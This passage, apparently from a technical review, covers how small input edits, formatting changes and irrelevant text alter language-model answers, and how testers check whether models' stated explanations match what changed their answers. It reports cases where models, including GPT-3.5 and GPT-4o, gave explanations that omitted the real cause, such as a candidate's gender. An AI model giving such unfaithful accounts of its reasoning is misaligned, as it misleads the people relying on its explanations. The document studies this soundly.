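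Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 38%. But the model was very sure about most biographies, and lowering the log-odds from 15 to 14.5 leaves the probability above 99.99%. The bias is real and consistent, but it would rarely change the answer to such an easy question. With a smaller set of 1,724 biographies and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the flip rates no longer differed significantly, but the regression still showed a significant difference.

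Ignoring the direction of changes may also explain one of the null results. Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people described by age, race and gender. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 comparisons with paraphrases was significant. These tests ignored whether a change raised or lowered the log-odds. If one edit always raises them by 1, and a paraphrase raises them by 1 half the time and lowers them by 1 the other half, the changes are the same size but only the first edit favours a group. Comparing signed changes would have been more informative.

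The reanalysis of another dataset, Q-Pain, has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't compare the sizes of the effects. Changing a patient's race or gender significantly affected GPT-2 Large's decisions about pain treatment in 5 of 28 comparisons. In 4 of those 5, a paraphrase also had a significant effect, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the model was reacting to rewording. But two significant effects can differ greatly in size, so it is better to subtract one from the other. They did this in a separate analysis of race and found no significant effect beyond that of the matched paraphrases.

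Yang and colleagues note that even a slight paraphrase can change the meaning of a medical case, for example by making a symptom sound more serious. The model might then have a good reason to change its answer, which would make the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect. They also note that their medical datasets are small, with only 100 cases in the MedPerturb tests. For both reasons, an edit may have an effect even when the test can't distinguish it from a paraphrase.

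### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, as Thatikonda and colleagues found with logic problems. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words made from random letters before questions from four benchmarks. This is much larger than a small edit, but it is still irrelevant to the questions. They ran each question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them.

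For each question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the pseudo-words minus its accuracy without them. Zhang and colleagues define *instability* as the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions, so gains and losses both count. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses. Sampling noise alone would push both measures above zero, so the researchers estimated that noise from the runs without pseudo-words and subtracted it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.5's instability was 4.6 points before this correction and 2.4 after.

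The table shows the corrected results for GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off. GPQA contains difficult science questions, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions in many fields, and SimpleQA tests factual knowledge.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without pseudo-words (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
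| GPQA | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| SimpleQA | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but on MMLU-Pro the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost 10 points. GPT-5.5 was also the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning. The highest instability (13.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and the largest worst-tail degradation (53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3) both occurred on GPQA. Average accuracy also shifted in some cases, with Gemini's rising by 8.5 points on GPQA.

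Different models changed their answers on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. Testers therefore can't reuse a list of fragile inputs found with another model.

Within one model, some questions are sensitive to more than one kind of irrelevant text. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by different kinds, including web pages and unrelated questions, had an average correlation of 0.37. The model's answer was also more likely to change when it was already unsure, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the answer would get better or worse.

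Shorter additions caused less instability, but even 10 tokens of pseudo-words caused some in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Reasoning also reduced instability without removing it. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly reduced its instability sharply, but more reasoning didn't always help further.

### One character between examples

Formatting can matter as much as words. Testers often put a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question, with separators between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including a new line, a comma and a question mark, and changed nothing else.

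On MMLU, the gap between scores with the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Su and colleagues could rank any of these three models first by choosing the separator. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", a gap of 45.6 points.

These gaps compare the best of 30 separators with the worst, so they overstate the effect of an ordinary switch from one separator to another. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all separators, much closer to its best score than to its worst. The effect also depends on the task. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was only 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

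Telling Qwen2.5 7B which separator the prompt used raised its average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. Part of the problem may be that the model can't tell where one example ends and the next begins.

A small edit can accidentally change the formatting, especially when a language model rewrites the text and drops a line break or adds a heading. If this happens in the target edit but not in the baseline edit, the tester may blame the edited word for flips that the formatting caused. A simple program can compare the line breaks, punctuation and separators in the original and both edited versions before the tester runs the model under test on them.

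## What a flip or its absence shows about reliance on a word

Suppose a model calls a film review positive, then calls it negative after a tester replaces the director's name. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, this flip proves that its answer to this review depends on the text the tester changed. It doesn't prove that the model associates that director with good films, or that the name affects its answers to other reviews.

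Before blaming the name, the tester has to exclude four other explanations:

- The edit changed the meaning enough to change the correct answer, as Morris and colleagues found with some synonym edits.
- The edited text is so unlike the training data that the model's answer to it has little to do with the name.
- The model was barely on the positive side, so almost any change could have flipped its answer.
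- A program tried many edits and reported the one that worked.

A matched baseline edit helps with the second and third, because it disturbs the same review by a similar amount. The fourth depends on how the tester found the edit. If 100 harmless edits each have an independent 1% chance of flipping an answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The answer does depend on that piece of text, but the flip is poor evidence that the word is special. The tester can learn more by making the same edit in reviews that weren't used in the search, and should report how many edits the program tried.

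### How flips mislead in both directions

A hypothetical classifier gives a review 2.0 points for "excellent" and 1.5 for the director's name, then subtracts 1.0. It answers "positive" if the total is above zero. The probabilities in the table come from applying the formula in the first section to the scores.

| The review contains | Score | Probability of "positive" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent" and the name | 2.5 | 0.92 | Positive |
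| Only "excellent" | 1.0 | 0.73 | Positive |
| Only the name | 0.5 | 0.62 | Positive |
| Neither | −1.0 | 0.27 | Negative |

The name alone is enough to make the classifier give a positive answer, but a tester who removes one word at a time sees no flips and may wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on the name.

Near the cutoff, a flip can make the model's reliance on a word look greater than it is. If another review scores 0.1, removing a word worth only 0.2 lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the answer, although the probability of "positive" only falls from 0.52 to 0.48. Removing "excellent" from the first review changed the score ten times as much without flipping the answer. In this classifier, removing a word flips a positive answer only if the word is worth at least as much as the review's score. Two models that give the name the same weight can therefore have very different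 flip rates if one has more reviews near the cutoff.

An irrelevant detail can also change a real model's probability for its answer without changing the answer itself. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote 155 sets of four physics problems. The problems in each set differ in one detail, and a program checks that this detail can't affect the correct answer. One set asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and mentions the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5 7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas, but its probability for that answer was 2.8 times as high with a floor of 10 square metres as with one of 80.

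Mishra and colleagues call a set "sensitive" if changing the detail lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which divides the probability by about 1.65 or more. Of the 140 sets in their main test, half were sensitive for Qwen and 23% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 25 sets were sensitive for both. A simple measure of Qwen's uncertainty about its next token predicted fairly well which sets were sensitive (0.727, where guessing scores 0.5). This would be expected if small influences matter most when a model is unsure.

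Changes in the correct answer's probability can be misleading too. For each set of four problems, the researchers compared the first with the other three and kept the largest fall. If the four probabilities were in random order, the first would be the lowest a quarter of the time, so three quarters of the sets would show a fall by chance. One of the largest falls came from a torque problem where the answer was 6.928 and the irrelevant number was 6.9. The correct answer's log-probability fell from −45.5 to −55.6, but Qwen had practically no chance of giving that exact answer in either case, and it got all four versions wrong.

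### When one word can stand in for another

Philosophers call an event *overdetermined* if it has several causes, each sufficient by itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that removing one of these causes leaves the outcome unchanged, even though each played a part. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle at the same time. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it.

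Mueller's reasoning about the parts of a neural network also applies to words. "Excellent" and the director's name are like the two rocks, since either is enough for a positive answer. In the toy classifier, recording probabilities reveals the name's effect, because removing the name lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.92 to 0.73. Recording probabilities wouldn't help if the classifier capped the total points for all words at 2.0. The review would then score 1.0 with or without the name, so removing it wouldn't change the probability.

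A second cause may also take effect only when the first is missing. Mueller's example is "backup" attention heads, which take over when researchers switch off other heads. Similarly, a text classifier could use a director's name only when it finds no words of praise. Removing the name from enthusiastic reviews would not reveal this, so the test should include reviews that express little opinion.

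Testing every combination of words would show whether the model relies on a given word, but ten words have 1,023 combinations. Mueller recommends adding a suspected cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. In the toy classifier, adding the name to a review with neither word raises the score from −1.0 to 0.5 and flips the answer, which shows a reliance on the name that deleting each word separately did not.

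It isn't clear how often redundancy hides a cause completely. Mueller notes that when several parts of a network favour the same output, their effects usually add up, so each part's contribution can still be measured. Nobody had yet found a group of parts in a large language model that were fully redundant and active at the same time.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting words can produce text that no one would write, and a model's answer to such text may be a poor guide to how it handles normal text. In an extreme example, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that seemed to matter least to the model's answer, for as long as the answer stayed the same. They did this with questions about a passage (SQuAD), questions about a picture (VQA) and the hypotheses in SNLI.

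On average, only about two words remained. For example, a model read a passage about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was cut to just "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Crowd workers did much worse on most of the shortened texts. The table shows their accuracy on examples that the models had answered correctly. The last column covers texts shortened in the same way after the researchers retrained the models.

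| Task | Original text | Shortened text | Shortened text, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The retraining taught the models to be unsure about shortened texts. Feng and colleagues maximised

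Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)),

where f gives the model's probabilities, x is a normal text with label y, and x̃ is a shortened one. H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, and λ sets how much the second part counts. Accuracy on normal text hardly changed. The shortest question about Tesla that kept the answer was now "spend Astor money on?", which a person can understand. Retraining on randomly shortened texts didn't have this benefit.

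These results make both a flip and its absence harder to interpret. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos", and the model's answer stayed correct. A person would need that word to know which team the question meant, so the missing flip reveals a real fault. The model may simply have matched "practice" with "practiced" in the passage's sentence about the Broncos. But the survival of "did" in the other question doesn't mean that the model originally relied on it, because the model was confident about almost anything.

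Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain a problem with measuring a word's importance by removing it. People take the resulting change in the model's output to reflect what the model learned about the word. The removal does cause the change, but if the edited input is unlike anything in the training data, the output also depends on arbitrary things, such as the random initial values of the model's weights.

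They imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure the importance of "excellent", a tester replaces it with a blank marker that the model never saw in training. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it gives the blank 0.90, "excellent" looks unimportant, and if it gives the blank 0.20, the word looks decisive. But nothing in the training data determined the blank's probability.

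Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from SNLI pairs and film reviews. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, training each model ten times from different random starting points. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with a blank marker or stopped the model from attending to them. Deleting the tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more on film reviews, and replacing them with lists of zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more.

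To remedy this, they also trained on texts with most of the words removed, keeping the original labels. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between removal methods. It lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

Feng and colleagues trained models to be unsure about a fragment, while Hase and colleagues trained them to give the original answer. The first approach seems better when the fragment no longer contains the evidence, since a confident answer would then be a guess. Both remedies produce a different model from the one the tester wanted to examine, so neither helps much in testing a finished chatbot.

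Removing one word from a 20-word review also disturbs it much less than removing half the words. For a small-edit test, it is usually enough to replace the word with another that fits the sentence and check that a second replacement gives the same result.

Unnatural inputs also make a search more likely to find words that appear to matter. Hase and colleagues used random search to look for the words whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. On one set of yes/no questions, confidence fell by 56 points in the ordinary model and 32 in the retrained one. They suggest that a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme with inputs it has never learned to handle.

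### Defect or real pattern?

Confident answers to nonsense look like a defect, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that a model's sensitivity to tiny changes can come from real patterns that people don't notice. They worked with images. In their terms, a *feature* f is any number computed from an input x, scaled to average zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

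E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over the data, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robust* if it stays useful after someone makes the most damaging change δ from an allowed set:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A *non-robust* feature is useful on normal data, but not after such changes. To find out whether these features carry real information, the researchers ran this experiment:

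1. Take a picture from one class, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until a trained classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on such pictures only, and test it on normal ones.

If the tiny changes were meaningless, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it scored 63.3% when the target classes were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training. When the target depended on the original class, with cat as the target for every dog, for example, it still scored 43.7%, even though everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong class.

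Two replies limit the conclusion. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of ordinary, robust features in the altered pictures could explain at least 23.5% out of an accuracy of 88%. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed altered pictures that exploit flaws in one classifier and don't reflect any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs".

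Researchers also disagree about how unfamiliar the real patterns are to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary features, because if they were, models should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. So for images, some sensitivity comes from real patterns and some doesn't, and the disagreement is mostly about the proportions.

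The argument only partly applies to text. A tiny change to every pixel can be invisible, but a reader can see any changed word. Many of the patterns in text also make sense to people. The director's name is a useful, non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because it predicts the label and a permitted edit removes it, but anyone can understand why it appears in positive reviews.

The relabelling experiment would also be harder to interpret with text. If a synonym edit turns "romantic" into "sappy" and the tester relabels the review as negative, the new label is partly right. A model trained on such reviews could learn ordinary sentiment from them, so Goh's objection would be stronger.

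The closest experiment with text is by Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They used a program to search for garbled strings that two small language models could translate back into normal sentences. They then gave five other models the strings, along with questions in normal English. The table shows the average percentage of questions these five models answered correctly.

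| Version of the text | Facts about invented things | Easy maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98 | 88 |
| Words shuffled, with exclamation marks inserted | 54 | 27 |
| Garbled by the search | 80 | 54 |

The models got information from text that people would find unreadable. But the garbled strings still contained many of the original words, and those words affected the models' internal state more than the rest. When Duan and colleagues prevented the search from using the original words, the results were much worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can pick out familiar words from noise than that they use a hidden language.

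Making the same edit with several independently trained models can help a tester find where a sensitivity comes from. If the edit affects many of them, the source is more likely to be a pattern in shared training data than a quirk of one model. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of their shortened SNLI texts to a second model, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, which is consistent with the telltale words that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI. By contrast, the pseudo-words that Zhang and colleagues put before exam questions affected different models on different questions. Even if the pattern in the training data is real, the director's name is still the wrong reason to call a review positive.

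### Which words change the model's expectations

Attribution scores have biases of their own, so they can't simply replace flips, even though flips miss so much. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random sequences of words or punctuation marks with random labels, so no position should have mattered. One common gradient-based method still strongly favoured certain positions, such as the start of the sequence. A method like this may therefore rank a word highest because of where it is.

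Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, avoided attribution scores by measuring how well a model predicts each token. A token's *perplexity* is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few "pivotal" words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". One prompt labelled the two sentences correctly as grammatical and ungrammatical, and a second prompt swapped them. For each token, the researchers compared its perplexity in the two prompts, then calculated

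plain proportion = (sum of the changes at pivotal tokens) / (sum of the changes at all tokens),

ignoring whether each change was up or down. A result of 1 means that the model's expectations changed only at the pivotal words. A second measure, the *normalized proportion*, takes the average share of a pivotal token and subtracts the median share of all tokens. It also takes account of direction.

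Prins and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Pivotal words consistently had more influence than other words, but rarely accounted for the whole change. On the normalized measure, pivotal words sometimes accounted for all of the change in a task about ambiguous sentences, but for at most about half in two grammar tasks and one about stereotypes. In the stereotype task, the full stops at the ends of sentences also contributed. Models could score well on a task without showing the expected pattern. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on cues linguists would not expect.

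This conclusion seems too strong. If two pivotal tokens together account for the whole change, their average share is 0.5, so the limit of about half in the grammar tasks may come from the formula. In a check with made-up words, where a single real word should have explained nearly everything, the measure reached only about 0.6. It is also normal for one word to change what a model predicts next, so a change at a later word doesn't mean that the model used the wrong cue.

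Perplexity also magnifies changes at rare words. If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its perplexity rises by 2. If it falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, its perplexity rises by 1,000, although the probability halves in both cases. Prins and colleagues chose perplexity partly for this reason, because they expected the wrong pivotal words to be very improbable. But a rare word elsewhere in the sentence can also dominate the total.

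This method is useful in a small-edit test because it can locate a change in the model's expectations even when the answer stays the same. It doesn't show whether a change at a full stop affects the answer.

### Switching off attention heads

Mishra and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen2.5 7B that made it sensitive to irrelevant numbers. They took 20 sets of problems in which an irrelevant number had the same unit as the answer and strongly affected the model's confidence. They then switched off four attention heads in layer 16 and measured

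recovery = (original fall in log-probability − new fall) / (original fall),

which is 1 if the irrelevant number no longer lowers the model's confidence. The average recovery was 1.87, and one head, number 11, produced almost all of it. Switching off the same head one layer later had no such effect.

Control experiments make it unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect. Random changes of the same size gave a recovery of 0.02, and switching off heads in another layer gave 0.37. Qwen's accuracy on 40 other sets hardly changed. However, replacing its layer 16 activity with activity from a problem where it had ignored the irrelevant number gave a recovery of 0.59, so part of the effect may not be specific to sensitivity.

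A recovery above 1 is also a little worrying, because it means Qwen became more confident with the distracting number than with the original one. The number still affected the model, but in the opposite direction. Capping each recovery at 1 gave an average of 0.97.

The researchers had also selected the four heads by search, using the same 20 sets, so they tested the heads on ten other sets. Recovery was above 0.5 for all five sets with an irrelevant quantity, such as a wall temperature. It was below 0.35 for four of the five sets that stated the same quantity in different units, so those probably involve another mechanism.

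The same approach gave no reliable effect in Llama 3.1 8B or a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Those models could still have a similar route, because backup heads could take over when others stop working. Even in Qwen, the experiment locates only part of the route by which an irrelevant number affects confidence, and it doesn't explain how the model learned to use it.

### Matching results to conclusions

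The table applies once the tester has checked that each edit had the intended effect on the correct answer and has ruled out random variation between runs.

| Pattern of results | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| One edit flips one answer | The answer to this input depends on the edited text |
| A search finds a flip after many attempts | This input has at least one edit that flips the answer, but ordinary edits may rarely do so |
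| Removing a word flips answers about as often as a matched baseline edit | The test found no special reaction to the word |
| Removing a word flips answers more often than the baseline, with several natural replacements | The model relies on the word for some inputs of this kind |
| The answer doesn't flip, but the probability consistently changes more than under the baseline | The model relies on the word, but not enough to change these answers |
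| Neither the answer nor the probability changes | The model doesn't need the word while the rest of this text is present |
| Removing either of two words has no effect on the answer, but removing both flips it more often than removing two comparable words | Either word is enough to keep the original answer |
| Removing a word causes no flip, but adding it to other texts does | The model can rely on the word when other evidence is weak or absent |
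| The same edit flips the answers of several independently trained models | A pattern in their shared training data is a likely cause |
| Perplexity changes mostly at the edited word | The model's expectations change there, but the answer may not depend on it |
| Switching off certain heads removes the effect of an edit, and control changes don't | Those heads help produce the effect in this model |

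## Checking a model's stated reasons against its flips

Testers can use small edits to check the explanations that chatbots give for their answers. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, then as positive after a tester inserts "Danish" before "film". If its explanation for the new answer is that the reviewer enjoyed the acting, with no mention of "Danish", the explanation omits the word that changed the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately describes what led to the answer, which even a sensible-sounding explanation may fail to do.

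### Inserting a word and searching the explanation for it

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, tested T5-base, a small language model that they had trained to give both an answer and an explanation. Their test works like this:

1. Record the model's answer to the original text.
2. Train an editing model, much like the one in MiCE, to fill short gaps in a text so that it fits a given label.
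3. Give the editing model a different label and have it suggest four insertions at each of four random positions.
4. Run the first model on each edited text and keep the insertions that change its answer.
5. Search the new explanation for the inserted words. If none of them appears, count the explanation as unfaithful.

For comparison, they also inserted random adjectives and adverbs. The table gives the range over four ways of training T5.

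| Task | Texts with a flip, random words | Texts with a flip, editing model | Flips unexplained, random words | Flips unexplained, editing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 35–39% | 50–60% | 54–60% | 41–53% |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 39–52% | 50–54% | 76–84% | 75–86% |
| Spotting the sentence that defies common sense (ComVE) | 34–42% | 47–51% | 74–83% | 67–80% |

In one SNLI example, the premise was "Two women having drinks at the bar" and the hypothesis was "Three women are at a bar". Inserting the irrelevant word "together" before "at a bar" changed the model's answer from contradiction to entailment. The model's explanation, "Two women are three women", did not mention the inserted word.

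The test also catches explanations that omit good evidence. When the premise described a man in a black suit, changing "A tall person in a suit" to "A tall person in a blue suit" correctly moved the answer from neutral to contradiction. But the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't mean the answer was wrong or that the model relied on a non-causal word.

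### Why copying the input passes this test

A model can get a perfect score on the test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because the explanation will then always include the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out this flaw in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They also point out that the test only counts flips, so an insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

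Their correction measures how far an insertion shifts the model's probabilities, using the *total variation distance*

TVD = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|,

where P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of label k before and after the insertion. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). A high score requires explanations to mention influential words and leave out the others.

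Here is an invented example with four insertions in a film review.

| Inserted word | TVD | Flip? | Mentioned by a model that copies its input | Mentioned by a selective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Danish" | 0.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "rainy" | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "recent" | 0.10 | No | Yes | No |
| "full" | 0.00 | No | Yes | No |

Both models pass the original test because both mention the two words that caused flips. The selective model's correlation is 0.99. The copying model's mentions never vary, so its correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero) and it gets no credit. If it sometimes left out a word at random, its expected correlation would be about zero.

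The two tests can rank explanations differently. When Llama 2 70B answered common-sense questions from the ECQA dataset and then explained its answers, it left out the inserted word after only 24% of flips, the lowest rate on any of three datasets. But the correlation was only 0.08, because its explanations mentioned most inserted words whether or not they affected the answer. On SNLI, it left out the word more often, after 29% of flips, but the correlation was higher, at 0.41.

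*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a study of 75 models, describes a weakness that the correlation also has. When flips are rare, mentioning unimportant words lowers the correlation a lot. Random insertions rarely change the answers of larger models. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of Qwen2.5 72B. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the words that cause flips and 20% of those that don't. If half of all insertions cause flips, the correlation between flips and mentions is 0.60. If one in a hundred does, the correlation falls to 0.15, even though the model mentions both kinds of words at the same rates as before.

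This favours short explanations, so Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plotted the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential ones and measured the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means that mentions don't predict influence, and 1 is perfect. Within each family, larger models scored higher.

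Large models' explanations can still omit a word that changed the answer. Qwen2.5 72B was given a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to judge whether "An older man is outdoors" followed. It assigned "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", it assigned "entailment" 93.8%, and its explanation was only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

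### Editing concepts instead of words

People usually explain a decision by citing concepts such as age or experience, not single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) therefore edited whole concepts. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, then rewrote the question to change or remove one of them at a time. The researchers ran each version 50 times on the model being tested and measured how much the edit changed the distribution of answers. They also had GPT-4o judge how often the tested model's explanations implied that the concept had mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across the concepts in a question.

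In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

The table shows the scores on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions, with 90% credible intervals.

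| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to say which model was the most faithful, but the individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale, and the model had to say who was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the edit removed any mention of the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help, though the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had led the model to avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations did not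 reveal this.

A tester can also edit the input so that the model's stated reasons no longer apply, then see whether its decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes this test for programs that match patients to clinical trials. When a program rejects a patient, a language model edits the patient's record to remove every stated reason for rejection and changes as little else as possible. Once the edited record has been checked, the program evaluates it. If the program still rejects the patient, its stated reasons were probably incomplete.

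### Asking the model to write the edit

A tester can ask a model to edit the input so that its answer would change, instead of asking it to explain the answer in words, and then run the model on the edited input. This requires the model to predict its own behaviour, whereas MiCE tries many edits on the classifier until one changes its answer.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On one-sentence film reviews, 42% to 99% of the edits produced the intended answer in a new conversation. The successful edits were large, with average edit distances of 42% to 80% of the text's length. On GSM8K maths problems, which the models had to edit to give a particular new answer, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time. For example, Llama 3.1 70B edited a problem to make its answer 25,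 but the correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26. Failures like this may reflect poor arithmetic more than poor self-knowledge.

The new conversation is essential. Mistral Small 24B's success rate on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86% when the earlier answer and the request for an edit remained in the context.

The smallest edit to a text that flips a model's answer is hard to find, so Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used descriptions with only two to four features. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000. The researchers ran each model on every combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would flip its answer.

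When asked only for an edit that would change the answer, models usually succeeded, but they changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks. But when it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Across seven models, only 2.9% of edits were the smallest possible.

When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, the models changed too little. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Over all three tasks, 14.9% of the edits were minimal, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. Unstable answers can't explain most of the failures, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income task also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the model never tried to predict how it would answer.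 Telling it to do so only raised its success rate on house prices from 21% to 23%.

Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer flips. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that on film reviews the success rate rose from 3% for Llama 3.2 1B to 82% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 17% to 94% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that readers had highlighted as evidence. But changing "dull" to "engaging" changes the correct answer, so any competent classifier should change its answer too. A model may therefore succeed just because it can write a positive review, without knowing what led to its first answer.

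Asking a model to list the important words and then edit only those usually moved its edits closer to the readers' highlights, but often made the edits less effective. For example, Qwen2.5 72B's success rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompt can make explanations look more human without making them more faithful.

### Using explanations to predict other answers

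In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that randomly inserted words are often irrelevant or make the text unnatural. An explanation of a medical judgement could be useful even if it leaves out an inserted adverb. They propose that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers to related questions.

They took real records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and formed 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In the six datasets other than moral dilemmas, the two cases differed in at most two features. For each pair, one of 18 models, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is

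gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

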